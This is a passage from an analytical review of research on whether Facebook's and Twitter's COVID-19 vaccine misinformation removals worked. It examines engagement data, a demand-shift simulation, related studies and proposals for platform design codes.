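| Venues | Angry reactions | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 0.49 (0.47–0.52) | 1.43 (1.39–1.48) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 0.54 (0.49–0.59) | 1.30 (1.24–1.37) |
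| Pro-vaccine pages | 4.80 (0.77–29.90) | 0.53 (0.04–7.15) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 1.77 (1.49–2.11) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

Broniatowski and colleagues infer from the fall in angry reactions that users found ways around Facebook's change, and they write in the abstract that anti-vaccine content became more likely to appear in newsfeeds. But they had no data on what appeared in anyone's newsfeed. Angry reactions would also have fallen if the change had worked as intended, because posts that provoke anger would have reached fewer people.

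The rise in other reactions is also ambiguous because it is a rise in their share of engagement, which can grow when people comment and share less. In the preprint, shares and comments on anti-vaccine pages fell much further below forecast than reactions did, so reactions would have made up more of the total even if nobody had changed which button they pressed. Broniatowski and his colleagues can reply that the average remaining post drew more engagement than forecast, which could raise its rank. But Facebook was also demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so a post with more reactions did not necessarily reach more people.

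The timing is also a problem because Facebook changed the weight about two months before the study's cutoff, which means the "prepolicy" trend already includes some of the response. The researchers attributed the shift in reactions to the removal policies in the preprint, but in the published paper they attribute it to the ranking change and treat it as another example of users adapting. That answers the objection about dates, but it means there is no evidence at this layer of how the platform responded to removals.

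### Demand for content elsewhere

Some evidence suggests that people look for other routes to removed content. Broniatowski and colleagues cite earlier research that associated the removal of anti-vaccine Facebook groups with more activity on Twitter. In their own data, they counted links to the video hosts BitChute and Rumble and the social network Gab, which all had looser rules than the mainstream platforms. After the cutoff, these links were 2.88 times as prevalent in anti-vaccine pages (2.38 to 3.48) and 3.41 times as prevalent in groups (3.19 to 3.64). Posts containing them also received 1.60 times the share of engagement in pages and 7.19 times the share in groups.

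Facebook's moderators can remove a post that links to a BitChute video, but not the video itself. A page can therefore direct readers to banned claims on other sites without stating them on Facebook.

But other companies were also removing COVID-19 vaccine misinformation, YouTube from 14 October 2020 and Twitter from 1 March 2021. An administrator who had always linked to YouTube videos would have had to link somewhere else once YouTube deleted them, whatever Facebook did. The preprint's finding that engagement with YouTube and Twitter links fell is consistent with this. The authors mention both companies' removals, and they can fairly answer that people kept seeking the content after it moved. The links are therefore reasonable evidence that demand continued, but poor evidence that Facebook's removals redirected it. They also provide little evidence about the layered hierarchy, since users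 can reach content elsewhere from any platform that allows outside links.

### A simulation of shifting demand

Broniatowski and colleagues also built a computer simulation, which the preprint's supplement describes in full. It runs in weekly steps, with separate versions for pages and groups. Each page or group publishes a random number of posts, and each post receives a random number of engagements. Average engagement per post declines steadily, at the rate the researchers estimated from the year before the policy.

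Removals in the simulation begin in week 53. Each moderator deletes one post a week from an assigned venue. A moderator who finds a post to delete has a fixed chance of adding another moderator. Moderators with nothing left to delete move to other venues. When the number of moderators passes 5,000, the simulation removes a batch of venues.

Removed content leaves behind unmet demand. When a venue disappears, its average engagement per post goes into a pool. When moderators delete posts, the average engagement of those posts goes into the pool too. (The supplement's formula for deleted posts appears to have this ratio upside down, dividing posts by engagements.) Some of the pool then returns as engagement in the remaining venues:

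$$\Lambda_{v,t}=\lambda_{v,t-1}+h_t\,p_{v,t}\,g$$

Here $\lambda_{v,t-1}$ is venue $v$'s average engagement per post in the previous week, $h_t$ is the pool of unmet demand, $p_{v,t}$ is the venue's share of all posts, and $g$ is the rate at which unmet demand becomes engagement. If the pool holds 200 engagements, a page publishes 5% of all posts, and $g$ is 7.5%, the page's average rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.75 engagements per post. As printed, the rules never subtract the converted demand from the pool, so the same lost content can raise engagement again the next week.

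The simulation reproduced the data from after the policy with $g$ at 7.5% for pages and 5% for groups. The team then changed one setting at a time and ran each version 500 times. The table compares engagement in each version with engagement in the original simulation, both soon after removals began and at the end.

| Change | Pages, week 60 | Pages, week 119 | Groups, week 60 | Groups, week 119 |
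|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ cut to a fifth | 0% | −54% | −12% | −68% |
| $g$ set to zero | −8% | −79% | −6% | −89% |
| Five times as many initial moderators | −52% | +10% | −69% | −4% |
| Moderators multiply five times as fast | −49% | −59% | −58% | −45% |
| Venue removals triggered at a fifth of the moderators | +1% | −44% | −34% | −44% |

Starting with five times as many moderators halved engagement in pages at first but made little lasting difference, because demand recovered faster than the number of moderators did. Reducing the conversion of demand worked slowly, but its effect lasted. The authors conclude that platforms could make removals more effective by reducing demand or making it harder to satisfy.

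However, sustained removal also worked in the simulation. When moderators multiplied five times as fast, engagement in pages ended slightly lower than when $g$ fell to a fifth. The authors reject this option because it would need a large, permanent force of moderators, which they consider too expensive. Nothing in the simulation suggests that Facebook's architecture would defeat a large enough effort.

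The simulation is weak evidence that demand shifted. The team took posting rates and the decline in engagement from prepolicy data, but chose $g$ and the moderation settings because they reproduced what happened afterward. With several settings free to vary, a good match is not surprising, and the preprint reports no formal test against a model with a different cause of recovery. Engagement per post declines in the simulation unless returning demand raises it. The team can defend the simulation as a way to state its explanation precisely, which is the purpose it gives in the supplement.

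The simulation also has no layers. Its venues do not link to one another, share posts or compete in a newsfeed. Displaced demand reaches the remaining venues automatically, so the access that the architecture is supposed to provide is already built into the simulation.

### How well the architectural explanation holds up

The behavior the team measured in the top two layers fell sharply. They wrote in the preprint that a successful policy would need to produce a sustained reduction in links between anti-vaccine pages. The published average, 30% of trend, comes close to that standard, although it cannot show whether the reduction lasted. Broniatowski and colleagues can answer that flexibility is a capacity, and that a few remaining links may be enough for people determined to find content. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test, because an increase in links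 would also have counted as evidence of flexibility.

The three layers also rest on different kinds of connection. A link from one page to another is a path that a reader can follow. Two groups that post the same link within 33 seconds have copies of the same content, but this doesn't give a user in one group a path to the other. The difference matters for a theory based on counting paths. *Flexibility Multipliers* (2016) found that Moses's measures behaved as predicted in control-flow networks, whose links show which step can follow another. In dependency networks, whose links show which part relies on another, the relationship was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

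Incomplete enforcement is a simpler explanation for much of the result. About two thirds of the anti-vaccine venues survived, so their followers could keep reading them. Broniatowski and colleagues' account adds to this explanation only for people who lost a page or group and looked for a replacement. The reconnected groups make it plausible that these people could find one, but the study cannot show how many did.

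## Reception, later evidence and proposals for governing platforms

News coverage mostly accepted the study's explanation, which was based on Facebook's design. NBC News' *New research reveals weakness in Facebook’s fake news policies* (2023) opened with it. New Scientist's *Facebook change to control covid-19 vaccine misinformation failed* (2023) reported that the researchers thought the removals had made anti-vaccine content more extreme, a stronger causal claim than the one in the published paper. CIDRAP kept closer to the results but wrongly reported that Facebook extended its rule to all vaccines five days, rather than two months, after the December announcement.

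Abroms, the senior author, told MedPage Today (*Facebook Efforts to Stymie Antivax Content Had Mixed Results*, 2023) that engagement had rebounded above its pre-policy level. The published paper supports neither this claim nor her remark in the university's news release. Her account is closer to the first preprint, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022), which reported that engagement in anti-vaccine pages dropped to 23% of its earlier level and recovered over six months. But engagement in pro-vaccine pages dropped to 30% in the same analysis, so most of the early fall was probably not caused by the policy.

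Outside researchers mainly commented on gaps in the data. Regina Royan, a physician at the University of Michigan, told MedPage Today that the study covered only English posts, and that there is some evidence that tools for identifying misinformation work even less well in Spanish. Hendrix, CIDRAP and MedPage Today published their reports without a response from Meta.

### Was it the first evaluation?

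According to GW Today, the researchers called their work the "first and only scientific evaluation" of Facebook's attempt to systematically remove misinformation and the accounts that spread it. CIDRAP and NBC News repeated the claim, which is defensible only if read narrowly.

Two of Broniatowski's co-authors, Gu and Abroms, had already evaluated an earlier Facebook policy on vaccine misinformation. In *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* (2019), Facebook promised to lower the ranking of pages and groups whose administrators posted vaccine misinformation, stop recommending them, and reject advertisements containing misinformation. Advanced Science News' *Vaccine misinformation moderately curbed by new Facebook policy* (2022) describes how Gu, Abroms and colleagues tracked likes on 172 pro- and anti-vaccine pages before and after the policy. Likes on anti-vaccine posts fell moderately, but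 the effect was much smaller, though still statistically significant, after the researchers adjusted for the number of subscribers. DFRLab's *Measuring the Near-term Success of Facebook’s Anti-Vaxx Crackdown* (2019) had made a quicker check of the 2019 measures, with mixed results.

These studies evaluated soft remedies, so they don't contradict the claim about removals. Other work comes closer to doing so. In 2022, Théro and Vincent studied Facebook's actions against accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation, and Mitts, Pisharody and Shapiro studied how the removal of anti-vaccine content affected discussion on social media. Broniatowski and his colleagues cite both. Their study was probably the first to follow a large set of anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook through the pandemic removals, which is a narrower claim than the one in the press release.

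Gu's result also raises the possibility that ranking content lower works better than removing it. The two studies can't settle this because one measured likes over some months and the other measured all engagement over more than a year. Measures short of removal don't always work either. Researchers in Sydney who studied Facebook's labels and reduced distribution in 2020 and 2021 found that users could get around them, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta’s success in suppressing misinformation on Facebook is patchy at best*.

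### Twitter as a test of the theory

If Facebook's layers make it moderately flexible, a platform without layers should be even harder to moderate. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined this prediction in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. On Twitter, any account can retweet any other, so users have many routes to the same content.

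Twitter announced on 16 December 2020 that it would start removing vaccine misinformation the following week. On 1 March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule, under which repeat offenders received increasingly severe penalties and eventually lost their accounts. It stopped enforcing both policies on 23 November 2022. The researchers hoped to use the interval between the introduction of the two policies to separate the effect of removing content from that of removing accounts, which they could not do for Facebook.

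They collected more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 from over 6.7 million accounts as users posted them, keeping those that contained "vacc" or "vax". They then linked accounts that had retweeted one another, dropped those with few connections, and used an algorithm to divide the rest into 25 communities. Six of these were skeptical of vaccines, and the team matched each with a similar pro-vaccine community, such as Canadian skeptics with Canadian supporters. Much as they had done for Facebook, they used each community's activity in the months before the policies to forecast its later activity.

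Skeptical communities produced about 25% of the tweets in the sample before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their retweet rate also rose, from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Canadian skeptics (odds ratio 5.31) and skeptical doctors (4.93) increased their share the most during the five-strikes period.

The most prominent US skeptics were an exception. Their community included half of the "Disinformation Dozen", twelve people whom the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had named as leading sources of anti-vaccine content. The table compares this community with its own forecast and gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

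| Measure | Content removal, Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | Five strikes, Mar 2021 to Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets (odds ratio) | 0.33 (0.28 to 0.38) | 0.78 (0.75 to 0.82) |
| Retweets per follower (risk ratio) | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 1.40 (1.37 to 1.43) |
| Quality of linked websites (change on a 0–1 scale) | +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | −0.07 (−0.08 to −0.05) |
| Share of tweets on skeptical topics (odds ratio) | 1.49 (1.35 to 1.63) | 0.84 (0.81 to 0.86) |

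Broniatowski and colleagues argue that concluding from these accounts alone that the policies had partly worked would miss the growth in neighboring communities, which retweeted one another heavily and overlapped with the US political right.

They found a similar pattern after 8 January 2021, when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts following the riot at the US Capitol. The community that had included President Trump's account produced a far smaller share of the vaccine discussion than forecast (odds ratio 0.14). But during the five-strikes period, two other right-wing communities, which the researchers call influencers and commentators, produced much larger shares than forecast (odds ratios 3.58 and 2.74).

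The rise from 25% to 60% is less informative than it looks because the skeptics' share also depends on how much other accounts post. If skeptics had posted as much as before while all other accounts cut their vaccine tweets by 78%, the skeptics' share would still have reached 60%. Supporters may well have lost interest once most people who wanted a vaccine had received one. The team collected tweets in real time, so the data also presumably include tweets that Twitter later deleted. The share therefore measures what people posted, which may differ from what stayed up for others to read.

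### Removing content and removing accounts

The two phases do not cleanly separate content removal from account suspension. Twitter suspended the 70,000 accounts in the middle of the content-removal phase, and it went on deleting tweets during the five-strikes phase. To address the second problem, the researchers added an analysis of Twitter's monthly reports on the number of tweets removed and accounts suspended. They tested whether each number predicted the following month's activity in each community, allowing for lasting differences between communities and for the previous month's activity.

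They conclude from this that removing content had limited efficacy and that removing accounts appeared counterproductive. The evidence for the second conclusion is fairly weak. Twitter published one figure a month for the whole platform, so the analysis has only 27 different values for each remedy, however many communities it includes. Twitter also probably suspended more accounts when misinformation was increasing. Using the previous month's figures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because if an increase lasted more than a month, suspensions would predict more misinformation even if they were reducing it.

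The paper also contains some apparent slips. It gives the same estimates and intervals for the prominent US skeptics' retweets per follower as for their increase in political and moral commentary, so one set is probably a copying error. The printed formula for comparing two communities subtracts their forecast variances instead of adding them. This mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the published intervals are wider for comparisons than for single communities, as they would be if the variances had been added.

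Broniatowski and colleagues deliberately describe their main results in non-causal language. A causal reading would require the vaccine rollout and the Capitol riot to have affected skeptical and pro-vaccine communities equally. But they say an increase in misinformation relative to the comparison communities would be clear evidence that the policies had failed to reduce it. They consider it highly implausible that an outside event hid a successful policy, arguing that such an event would need to begin at the right time, affect mainly skeptics, outweigh the policy's effect and last for about two years.

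The vaccine rollout, already a problem for the Facebook study, meets those conditions fairly well. It began in the same month as Twitter's first policy, and the mandates that followed gave opponents something to protest through 2021. The researchers tentatively interpret the increase in tweets about civil liberties as a backlash against moderation, but it could equally be a response to the mandates. Skeptical activity might also have grown even more without the policies.

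The results are compatible with the prediction that Twitter is harder to moderate than Facebook, but they don't establish it. The Facebook study counted posts and total engagement in selected pages and groups, while the Twitter study measured shares of tweets and retweets per follower, and the companies enforced different rules. The researchers also point to Reddit, where communities form a structure closer to a tree and earlier studies suggest that moderation has worked better. The order of the three platforms fits the theory, but they are a small sample and differ in many other ways.

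### Removals that appear to have worked

McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues examined the same removal of 70,000 accounts in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) and reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that less misinformation circulated afterward, both from the removed users and from people who had followed them. Broniatowski and colleagues object that McCabe's team did not compare communities or follow the effects over the long term. The two teams also measured different outcomes, so their results can both be right. Followers of banned accounts could have shared less misinformation of all kinds while other communities took up a larger share of the conversation about vaccines.

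A study by two Meta employees challenges the architectural explanation more directly. Thomas and Wahedi's *Disrupting hate* (2023) examined six occasions when Facebook removed known members of banned hate organizations. It tracked the organizations' audiences, which outside researchers could not do with CrowdTangle, and found that audience members consumed and produced less hateful content on average after the removals. Facebook had the same pages, groups and newsfeed in these cases, so if its design left users so many other routes, audience members should have been able to find similar content elsewhere on the platform.

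Broniatowski and his colleagues could answer that a hate organization depends on its leaders more than opposition to vaccines does. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that the type of community matters, which offers some support for that answer. But if it is right, architecture explains less of the result, and demand and a movement's organization explain more. Facebook also removed these organizations' known members in concentrated actions, whereas most of the anti-vaccine pages and groups survived.

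People may also leave for other platforms. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panels of 112,705 people to study what happened when the social network Parler went offline in January 2021. They report in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* that Gab, Rumble and similar sites grew while Parler was offline. A ban can thus reduce an audience on one platform without reducing the total. Researchers do not agree on whether such bans work overall, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*.

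### What people saw, and whether it mattered

None of this work on Facebook and Twitter measured whether misinformation changed anyone's decision about a vaccine. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate that effect in a May 2024 *Science* paper, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* summarizes. They combined survey experiments on the effects of vaccine stories with Facebook's data on how many people saw links to such stories.

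In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had rejected. A single false claim lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people saw headlines from 90 widely shared articles. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was harmful, whether or not the headline was accurate.

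The researchers then looked at 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that Facebook users shared in the first three months of 2021. These links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to content that fact-checkers had flagged. Unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories, often from mainstream news outlets, received far more views. The team estimates that flagged and unflagged content together lowered vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points per US Facebook user, almost entirely because of the unflagged stories. They also estimate that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content.

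That figure is an extrapolation from intentions measured in surveys. About 5.4 million people make up 2.3% of Facebook's 233 million US users, so the figure holds only if a little over half of the changed intentions would have led to a vaccination. The data also cover only links, not photos, videos or plain text. The result still matters for the Facebook study, because removing every false post might have changed vaccination rates very little when most of the discouraging material people saw broke no rule. Flagged links may have had few views partly because Facebook was already ranking them lower, so their low view count doesn't show that moderation was unnecessary.

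Meta's own researchers had identified the same gray area. The D.C. Attorney General obtained about twenty internal studies after a subpoena in 2021 and nearly two years of litigation, and published redacted versions in October 2024. Participants in one Meta study counted misleading posts as misinformation even when each fact in them was true. Meta sorted such content into four tiers internally, but the attorney general said the company never made clear to users how much of it would stay up.

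The internal studies also suggest that incomplete enforcement explains part of the Facebook result. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts, or 0.016% of the people who posted vaccine-hesitant content, accounted for half the views of that content. Removing so few accounts would have taken little work, although others might have replaced them. In a May 2021 study, group administrators reported claims that Meta had said it would remove, such as that vaccines change people's DNA.

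Meta's researchers described vaccine hesitancy as "rampant" in the comments under posts about the vaccines, with an especially high concentration of misleading comments under posts from health authorities. This exposes a weakness in the Facebook study, in which Broniatowski and his colleagues counted comments as engagement without analyzing their content, a limitation they don't discuss. A comment attacking vaccines on a pro-vaccine page therefore counted as pro-vaccine engagement, which may have distorted the comparison series.

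The attorney general treats these studies as evidence that misinformation harmed users, but much of the evidence is correlational. In one study, users who had interacted with misinformation were more than twice as likely to lack interest in vaccination as those who had not, but people who already distrusted vaccines would have been more likely to interact with such posts. Meta said the reports were meant for internal readers who understood their limitations, and that it did not vouch for their accuracy or completeness.

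### Building codes for platforms

In their Facebook paper, Broniatowski and colleagues propose that designers consider how a platform's architecture affects public health and perhaps develop codes for it, similar to building safety codes. Broniatowski told GW Today that discussion of social media and AI governance focuses largely on content or algorithms and should also cover design. He compared platforms to airports and stadiums, which architects design for a purpose but which must still have safe exits, plumbing and fire protection. He said industry, government and community organizations usually write such rules together and could do the same for platforms.

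Neither the paper nor the press release lists any specific rules. The study's account of Facebook suggests what a code might regulate, such as:

- how many groups one page can administer
- how quickly someone can post the same link in many groups
- how much reactions count in ranking the newsfeed
- how easily a new group can recruit members from one that Facebook has removed

The study did not test any of these proposals. Facebook kept its basic structure of pages, groups and newsfeeds throughout, so the data cannot show what effect a different structure would have had. The simulation doesn't help much because it has no layers to rearrange. A platform could test a rule fairly directly by, for example, delaying repeated links in a random selection of groups and measuring how many people still saw the content. Building codes are based on this kind of evidence about materials and fires, but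 little of it exists for social media.

One objection is that the same features serve useful communities. In the Facebook data, coordinated posts from pro-vaccine pages and groups often linked to sites that helped people find a dose, such as vaccinefinder.org. A delay on repeated links would have slowed those posts too. Patient groups and disaster volunteers also need to reach people quickly and to replace a channel that fails. Because the theory treats control and flexibility as a trade-off, it implies that a code that made Facebook less flexible would cost everyone some of this ability.

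The code raises harder free expression problems if governments enforce it. When US politicians threatened laws against vaccine misinformation in 2021, Techdirt's *Anti-Vaxxers Countermeasures Show Why It's Not So Simple To Just 'Delete'* argued that the politicians must have known such laws were unconstitutional. Design rules have an advantage because they can apply to all groups, whatever their members say. But limiting how many people someone can reach still limits speech, and a government that adopted design rules to suppress a particular opinion would invite the same constitutional challenge.

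Such rules would reduce the activity that platforms earn money from, and small companies would find compliance harder than Meta would. A large reduction in harm might justify these costs, but nobody has yet shown how large the reduction would be.

### Meta's rules and data access since 2022

Meta has meanwhile moved toward less moderation. In July 2022 it asked its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, to reconsider the COVID-19 rules, as Gogarty (2022) reported in *Facebook considers eliminating its COVID-19 misinformation policies*. In June 2023, after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over, Meta stopped applying those rules except in countries that still had their own emergency declarations. In January 2025 it announced it would end its US fact-checking program and rely on notes written by users instead.

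There is little sign that the study influenced these decisions. Meta ended most of the COVID-19 rules three months before the paper came out, though the preprints were already public. It said it made that change because the emergency had ended, and in 2025 it cited free expression and mistaken enforcement. A company could use the finding that removals didn't clearly reduce engagement to justify removing less, while Broniatowski and his colleagues use it to argue for changing the platform's design.

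In discussing their paper's limitations, the researchers also urged platforms to keep public data available. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which would let researchers measure exposure as well as engagement. But researchers must apply for access and do most of their analysis inside a controlled environment, which makes it harder to save independent copies of posts before they disappear. Broniatowski's team relied on such copies to study the removals.
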